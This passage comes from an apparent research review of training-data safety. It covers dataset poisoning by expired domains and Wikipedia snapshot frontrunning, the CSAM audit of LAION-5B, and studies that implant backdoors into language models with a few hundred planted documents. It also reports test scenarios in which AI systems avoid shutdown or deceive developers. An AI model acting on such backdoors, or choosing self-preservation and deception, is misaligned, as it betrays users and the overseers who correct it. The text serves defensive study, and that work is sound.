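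The advantage of including 4chan data is less clear in other results. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium intervention and the C4 model scored 13.3 with strong intervention, at almost the same loss. With supervised fine-tuning, a very common form of post-training, the 4chan data improved ToxiGen results by less than two points. In a test with prompts optimised to break the models' safeguards, strong intervention cut attack success to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4 model. The test used 200 prompts, so the difference is 15 successful attacks, which could be chance.

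Li and colleagues added posts from one forum to a corpus already cleaned with a word list, whereas most developers have to decide what to do with the many kinds of toxic text in a raw crawl, most of them less concentrated. The best share of toxic text may also be different for a larger model.

### Tests from 2026

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused the data from *Safety Pretraining*. All five had worked on that earlier paper, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe pages and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and labels after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training, so the 100% model saw only safe pages.

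With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base models, and the 100% model was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best, probably because the method depends on a strong association between the marker and harmful text. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more easily in models trained on the labels early. A later start leaves less room for the added material, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and amount.

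These results don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose cleanest data produced the least toxic base model. Li and colleagues scored the rudeness of continuations, while Sam and colleagues counted how often a model went along with a harmful request, which it can do politely. Sam and colleagues also compared safe-only training with added safety material, and had no model trained on the unfiltered pages. Their result therefore shows that the additions helped, but not whether deletion made a model worse than leaving the corpus alone.

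In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a 500-billion-token corpus with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* and treated pages scored 3 or more, 5.5% of the tokens, as harmful. One baseline model, with three billion parameters, was trained on the whole corpus, and another got no training signal from the harmful pages. For other models, they added short first-person comments to the harmful pages and to an equal amount of harmless text. In these comments, an assistant judged the content against a written set of values.

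After the same post-training, every model trained on the comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) better than both baselines. This is further evidence for labelling, from a mostly different team working at a somewhat larger scale. It doesn't show that the harmful pages were necessary, because the comments on harmless text might have produced some of the gain.

### Text about AI systems

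Text that is neither rude nor dangerous can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research on deceptive models. They suspected that a model trained on such text and then told that it is an AI assistant would be more likely to act like the machines in the stories.

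Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. The second used web text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The filter took out 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and other web text replaced it. The last two used the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

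The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned one served the AI's own power or survival, for example by avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
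|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Deletion clearly helped here, although adding good examples helped much more. The harm from the bad examples is less certain. The rise from 45% to 51% might reflect weaker preferences rather than worse ones, because a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The rise also did not appear in the textbook scenarios. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance.

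Much of the difference remained after all four models went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which resembles the 4chan result. Adding good examples lowered average benchmark scores by two to four points, and it did not protect models from the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

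The 2026 results on timing differ. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that comments added late were enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, but that only comments from the start of training improved its choices in moral dilemmas. This may be because the artificial documents showed AI systems in situations much like those in the test questions, while the comments taught general values that the model had to apply to new situations.

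The effect may also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained their largest model, which had 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about following a charter of rules late in pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The post-training used by Tice and colleagues was not designed to contradict what the artificial documents taught, so their 9% figure doesn't show how well those lessons would survive post-training that was.

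## Image datasets that changed after collection, and illegal images found in them, 2023 to 2026

Text filters usually score documents that the developer has already stored. The maintainers of many large image datasets instead publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures later. A model can therefore train on a different picture from the one a filter approved.

### Building a list of image links

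The non-profit organisation LAION released LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset has about 5.85 billion entries, each with an image's web address, its caption and a few scores. According to Carlini and colleagues, maintainers distribute links instead of the images because the images in a set this size take up several hundred terabytes, many are under copyright, and some raise privacy concerns.

LAION took its links from Common Crawl, along with the "alt text" that describes a picture to people who can't see it. Alt text is often useless, so LAION scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns the image into a vector u and the caption into a vector v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

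s(image, caption) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

LAION scored how well each caption fit its image, then kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored above 0.26. A photograph of a dog on a beach might score 0.33 with the caption "brown dog running on sand" and 0.15 with "click to enlarge", so only the first pair would enter the dataset. An illegal image with an accurate caption would pass this filter because the score measures only how well the caption and image match.

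LAION trained a second classifier to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely an image is to be pornographic or otherwise unsafe. It published this score, called p_unsafe, with the links so that users could choose their own threshold. It warned at the time that harmful content might remain even in the "safe" subset.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, has a safety filter that compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors for a list of unsafe concepts and flags the image if it is too close to any of them. Anyone who can poison a CLIP model's training data may therefore be able to mislead filters that use that model.

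### Pictures swapped after indexing

If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and put a different picture at a web address listed in the dataset. The dataset still has the old caption and scores for that address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, then checked which of the expired domains were for sale. The next table covers five of the datasets.

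| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images for under $1,000 on the day it was released. This was possible because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its developers spent collecting links.

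The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M in 2023, which is about 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors and other errors in models by altering 0.01% of the training data or less, but they let the attacker write the captions too, while someone who buys an expired domain controls only the images.

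Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether pictures alone were enough. They replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M, using 1,000 replacements for each of ten target pictures, or about one image in 400,000 per target. A CLIP model trained on the result gave the wrong label to six of the ten. In a second test, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with nine. The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model and ten targets per test, but the tests show that poison can corrupt a safety score as well as a label.

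An attack on a published dataset also works only if people still download it. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error to every image request, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. In LAION-400M, 175 million of the 408 million images had changed in some way within about five months of release. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found none that looked malicious. In CC-3M, where they had the original pictures, they found one domain that had a new owner and different images, and the owner was using it to show advertisements. They checked only CC-3M domains with more than ten images, so they could have missed a small attack.

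### Edits timed to a snapshot

Some datasets, such as the periodic snapshots of Common Crawl and Wikipedia, store the content itself. Buying a domain later can't alter a snapshot, but a snapshot can preserve a bad edit that was online for only a few minutes. Even if Wikipedia's volunteers remove the edit soon afterwards, everyone who trains on that snapshot still gets it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack "frontrunning" because the attacker edits the page just before the snapshot is taken.

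Wikipedia's snapshots followed a regular public schedule, so an outsider could predict roughly when each article would be copied. The researchers combined the error in those predictions with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reversed changes. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia could have reached a snapshot. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

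They made no edits, so these are calculations, not the results of an attack. Limits on how fast one account can edit, and bans on abusive accounts, would make edits on that scale very unlikely. An attacker targeting a few articles would be less affected and could try more than once.

### What a hash guarantees

The researchers proposed defending against swapped pictures with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and recommended the SHA-256 function. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

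The maintainer computes a hash h = H(x) for each original image x and publishes h beside the link. The user downloads an image x′, computes H(x′), and keeps the image only if H(x′) = h. A match guarantees, for all practical purposes, that the file is identical to the one the maintainer hashed. It doesn't show that the original was harmless, because an image that was poisoned before the maintainer hashed it will also pass the check.

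LAION (2024) reports in its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset, that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, after the research by Carlini and colleagues. Unless LAION used copies saved earlier, those hashes can't reveal whether an image was swapped between indexing and early 2023.

The check also rejects harmless changes, because a website that resizes, crops or recompresses a picture produces a different file. Carlini and colleagues measured this on CC-3M with the original images from 2018:

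| CC-3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the original hash | 1.1 million |

The check would discard 62% of the pictures still online. Nearly all of those rejections would probably be false positives, because the researchers found so little suspicious activity in CC-3M.

COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes because similar images get similar hashes. Checking images against these hashes would keep many of the resized ones, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider this a meaningful defence against poisoning, because an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

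The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now include SHA-256 hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes, which users have to turn on, to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three datasets released after the first version of the research had no hashes.

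Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that its attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. They added that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users preferred a more accurate model to a more secure one.

### Changing the timing of snapshots

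Hashes can't stop frontrunning, because the official copy already contains the bad edit and would match its own hash. The researchers proposed two changes that would give editors more time to revert bad edits.

One defense is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who can't predict when an article will be copied has to keep the bad edit online throughout. English Wikipedia's editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, the snapshot would have a roughly 90% chance (1 − 2.5/24) of missing a bad edit that stayed online for 2.5 hours.

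The other is to delay the snapshot's release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that increasing the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reversed from 50% to 90%.

Neither proposed defence guarantees a clean snapshot. Editors watch some articles and languages less closely, an attacker can use several accounts to restore a malicious edit, and a subtle edit may look valid to every human reader. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the weakness and the defences. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either defence.

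Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors to review pages and no trusted original to compare them with. The researchers suggested accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This would also exclude most rare material and do little about text that people plant in public comments on respectable sites.

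### The search of LAION-5B

Hashes also helped investigators find illegal images that nobody had planted as poison. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology.

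He described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It began in September 2023, after an outside party reported suspicious entries and got no response. The researchers used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. By default, the service accepted five requests a second. At that rate, checking half a million links would have taken a little over a day, but checking all 5.85 billion would have taken about 37 years, so the researchers had to guess where illegal images were most likely to be.

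1. They selected links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and also used keywords in the captions.
2. They sent these links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images. The researchers did not download or view them.
3. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts may lawfully look at such images. C3P confirmed cases and removed errors.
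4. They searched for the nearest neighbours of confirmed images, which are the images with the most similar CLIP vectors. This gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which went back to PhotoDNA.
5. They ran candidates that PhotoDNA did not recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
6. They compared file hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

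The third step made the fourth more reliable, because if PhotoDNA had matched a harmless image by mistake, the neighbour search would have returned more harmless images like it. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first segment of LAION-5B's multilingual part, so even a few confirmed images could start a much wider search.

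404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. The others may also have been real cases, since C3P confirmed matches only where it could.

The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the researchers checked no longer worked, and illegal images are more likely than most to disappear. Thiel thought the total was at least 30% higher than his count and guessed that it could be two to five times as high. The researchers also concentrated on images with high unsafe scores, so they would have missed many that LAION's classifier had wrongly rated safe.

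LAION had tried to remove such material before release. According to Thiel, its filter used CLIP to compare images with a set of keywords, including "underaged". He considered "underaged" a poor keyword because it is a legal concept that an image model doesn't learn well. He argued that LAION could have removed every known abuse image by working with a child-safety organisation during the crawl.

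Removing known illegal images from a dataset does not by itself make an image generator safe. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the presence of these images did not necessarily have a drastic effect on a model's output, because the model could combine the concepts of children and sexual activity from other images. Thiel therefore recommended larger changes to the dataset, such as removing explicit material or images of children altogether.

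### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and told users to delete or clean their copies. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, not the researchers. Withdrawing the dataset did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the images.

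Anyone could compare the corrected list with the old version to find the removed links, some of which might still lead to abuse images. To address this risk, LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time.

To find the illegal images without opening any links, LAION used hashes it had computed in 2023 to defend against poisoning. It compared them with lists from C3P, Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and reports abuse images.

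| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

At most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches came from the two large lists, so at least 1,089 came only from Stanford's much shorter list. Using only exact hashes of known images would therefore have missed about half of the suspected links that LAION eventually removed. Stanford had also used perceptual hashes, neighbour searches and a classifier. Some of its additional matches may have been false alarms, because LAION matched all the hashes without looking at the images.

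On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.5 billion image-text pairs, in two versions. The "research" version removes images with p_unsafe above 0.95 if their text also contains suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries, of which about one in 29,000 was a suspected CSAM link. The "research-safe" version removes all images with p_unsafe above 0.45, about 176 million entries, to exclude most pornography.

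LAION chose a threshold of 0.95 because, it reported, most CSAM matches scored above 0.99 and none scored below 0.95. But in the same announcement, LAION said Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95. High scores among the known cases are also weak evidence for a threshold, because Stanford had started by searching images with high scores.

LAION said that 2,236 was an upper bound on the links to material its partners knew of, and that this refuted claims of many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead by 2024, which supports LAION's view that the number of working links was smaller. But LAION compared exact hashes, so it could have missed recompressed copies of known images, and its count excluded images that no organisation had seen.

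### Known images and new ones

The defence against split-view poisoning keeps only files that match a hash list, so a harmless change to a file causes a false positive. A blocklist removes matching files instead, which means the same change lets an illegal image through. Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material* says that C3P's detection system uses perceptual hashes as well as exact ones to catch images with minor modifications.

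Hash matching can detect an image only after an analyst has found it, judged it and added its hash to a list. Finding new material takes a classifier that generalises from examples, which most researchers can't lawfully collect. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020), in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe the legal and ethical limits on collection as a barrier to research and propose detectors that use file metadata instead of the images. Thiel likewise said that researchers may not search for the material and must report it if they come across it.

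The same limits make a classifier hard to evaluate. Only a few organisations can lawfully check flagged images, so an ordinary research team can't estimate precision, and it can't assemble a test set to measure recall either. Precision would also be low, as it is for rare poison. If LAION-5B contained 5,000 illegal images, near the top of the range Thiel guessed, and a classifier had 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one in 1,200 flagged images would be illegal.

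A developer who only wants a clean dataset can delete every flagged image without reviewing it, as LAION did with 65 million images, but identifying victims or reporting cases to the police requires much higher precision.

### Audits and practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset used for developing AI moderation tools* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P found the images through image matching and manual review, and did not search for material it had not seen before.

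That is about one image in 1,000, roughly 2,500 times the share of suspected links in LAION-5B. The two audits used different methods and categories, but a much higher rate is plausible in a dataset made up largely of explicit images. The collection had been available for download, unchecked, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier that was trained on it to filter unsafe images. In a sample of 50 works, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model.

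Large companies can scan the images before training, which also catches content that changed after its link was indexed. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it gathered in 2025 and removed them before training. According to NewsX, Amazon compared the data with hashes of known material, got nearly all of it from outside sources such as the public web, and admitted that it tends to over-report. Its total may include many false positives and can't be compared directly with the validated count for LAION-5B.

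Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data but isn't saying where it came from* reports that NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, although many readers had taken the rise as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

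The reports were also of little use to investigators because Amazon did not say where it had found the images. Amazon told Engadget that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that it would not have the information needed to make its reports actionable. A scan can protect a model without recording where an image came from, but investigators usually need that record to find a victim or an offender.

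Commercial tools now combine the two approaches that Stanford used. Thorn (2025) offers AI developers hash matching to find known abuse images in image and video training sets, and a classifier to find new ones. Thorn claims "comprehensive detection" of both in its product description, but gives no recall or false positive rate.

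## How many planted documents are enough, and why random junk matters less, 2024 to 2026

No filter catches everything, so a developer needs to know how many planted documents it takes to change a model. In early experiments on language models, researchers mostly poisoned the data for later training stages, because pretraining a new model for each test is expensive. Since 2024, several teams have pretrained models on text with known amounts of poison. For simple backdoors, success depended on the number of planted documents, and a few hundred were enough. Far greater amounts of random junk did little or no harm to large models.

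### Which effects survive post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the forerunner of the Olmo 3 corpus. In most runs, 0.1% of those tokens were poison, scattered at random. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers assumed that an attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so they used the formats of five other models.

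They then gave every model ordinary post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows what remained afterwards, compared with unpoisoned models that had the same post-training.

| Attack | Behaviour the poison teaches | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a hand-written attack got from clean models |
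| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or one false answer | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The denial-of-service models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. Post-training did not entirely erase the jailbreak poison either. When the trigger was present, the jailbreak-poisoned models often wrote incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these models were too weak to learn coherent harmful answers, which a more capable model might learn.

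For belief manipulation, the researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as the areas of Texas and California. For each comparison, they put 40 questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the attacker's choice than to its opposite. This test only compares the probabilities of two prepared sentences, so it doesn't show how often the model would make the false claim unprompted.

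Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller doses of the denial-of-service poison. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but was unclear at 0.0001%. Because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of tokens, such as a million, or a fixed share of the data, such as one token in every 100,000.

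### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a more dangerous kind of false belief, medical misinformation, in a *Nature Medicine* study. They simulated an attack that added false medical information to a popular training set, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone Health, the lead team's institution, identifies the set as The Pile.

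Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, a 4.8% increase in harmful content in the model's output after researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. They generated the 2,000 articles of misinformation for five dollars. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful with this amount of misinformation, and over 10% with ten times as much. The two figures need not conflict, because the 4.8% is an increase and the 7% seems to be a total.

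The poisoned models passed standard tests of medical performance, which a model can pass while still being wrong about vaccines. According to TechSpot, the researchers also tried to repair the models with prompts and instruction tuning, but failed.

They therefore developed a check on the model's output. An algorithm picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the answer's phrases with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of validated relations between terms. For a claim that a certain drug treats a certain disease, the algorithm would look for that relation in the graph and flag the claim if it found no support. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study, reports that the check could catch around nine-tenths of harmful content.

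Because such a check doesn't depend on where an error came from, it can catch both planted misinformation and what Alber and colleagues called "incidental" poisoning, the false claims that people post with no thought of AI training. But it needs a reliable graph for the subject, and it could wrongly flag a true finding too recent to be in it. It also doesn't protect other users of a poisoned corpus.

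The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many for a corpus 20 times the size, so the estimate assumes the attacker must supply the same share of the data.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption for backdoors. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The largest model therefore read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training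 72 models in total.

The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its continuations. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The next table shows results for 250 planted documents, or about 420,000 tokens. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

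| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share of tokens | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked at every model size, although the planted share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 as the models grew. The effect was weakest in the smallest model, whereas the 13-billion-parameter model should have been the hardest to poison if the share had been decisive. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

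The timing also suggests that the number of planted documents matters. With 500 planted documents, all four models began to respond to the trigger about a quarter of the way through training, when they had seen roughly 125 of the documents. The lowest successful dose, 420,000 tokens, roughly agrees with the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who got a clear effect from one million poisoned tokens but not from 100,000. The attacks and training differed, so this is only a loose comparison.

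Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding poisoned examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the rate.

However, the attack needed more examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each weight update. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. A real attacker's documents would probably be too scattered for this to matter.

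The figure of 250 is specific to one simple attack. Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the German backdoor became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Packing the poison so densely probably raised that number. The amount of clean text in Pythia's earlier training made little difference, even when one version had four times as much as another.

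### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so a few hundred bad examples can make up a large share of it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

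They repeated this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and taught that model the language switch too. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

For the Llama runs, they fitted an equation to the attack success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

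By this equation, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000, so the attacker needs about three more examples when the dataset is 100 times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit equally well, so the curve is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

The developer's settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of examples needed for the GPT-3.5-turbo language switch rose from 20 to 90.

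*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write text. Its backdoor made a fine-tuned agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, the study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Runs commonly installed it once they had about 1,000 poisoned examples.

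The threshold was much higher than in the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo tests, perhaps because the behaviour was more complex or because *SilentCall* counts a backdoor as installed only if it works at least 90% of the time. The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. If they outnumbered clean ones, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect.

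### Does later training remove a backdoor?

A developer who misses some poison may still weaken its effect in later training. Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the German backdoor slowly faded. The rate varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause. In another run, five poisoned batches near the end of training left a backdoor that still worked some of the time after the remaining clean training. At first the model also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find.

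Clean data counteracted the poison better in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. Poison placed at the end worked with 100 or more examples, but only if the learning rate stayed high. The number of poisoned examples is a good predictor of attack success when they are spread evenly through training, and a worse one when they are bunched at one end.

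The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, since German answers stood in for harmful ones. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not be able to target it as precisely.

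Other evidence on whether poisoning survives post-training is mixed. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the denial-of-service attack survived but the jailbreak did not. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. But Hubinger's team planted its backdoors through fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to poison from a web crawl.

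*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a test closer to current practice, in which poisoned base models went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then a form of reinforcement learning. After all three stages, one kind of poison worked 1.3% of the time in a model with 600 million parameters and 4.8% of the time in one with 1.7 billion, though the interval for the larger model is wide, from 0.2% to 7.4%. A model trained without poison never produced the planted behaviour. Even a low success rate could be serious for an agent that runs commands on someone's computer, since an attacker may be able to trigger the backdoor many times.

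Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, so they did not claim to have shown a complete attack on a working chatbot. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours require more documents. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models well above 13 billion parameters, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safeguards.

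Anthropic also argues that the exact number of poisoned documents matters less to attackers than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This seems to assume that one long page works as well as many short ones, which is doubtful if the poison has to appear in many separate training updates.

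### Junk at much higher doses

Mohri and colleagues studied data that nobody had designed to mislead a model, and found that larger models eventually do best on unfiltered web text. They compared a random sample of Common Crawl, with about 670 million tokens, to five filtered versions of it. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on various amounts of this text, sometimes repeating it many times. Their main measure was the loss on two cleaned web corpora and a set of synthetic educational texts.

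The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on the full sample as on four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Among the models large enough to do best on the full sample, the larger ones did so earlier in training.

The strictest filter, the complete DataComp-LM pipeline, kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which may have been too little for a fair test. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens from that pipeline. A large enough model, trained for long enough, still did better on the full sample.

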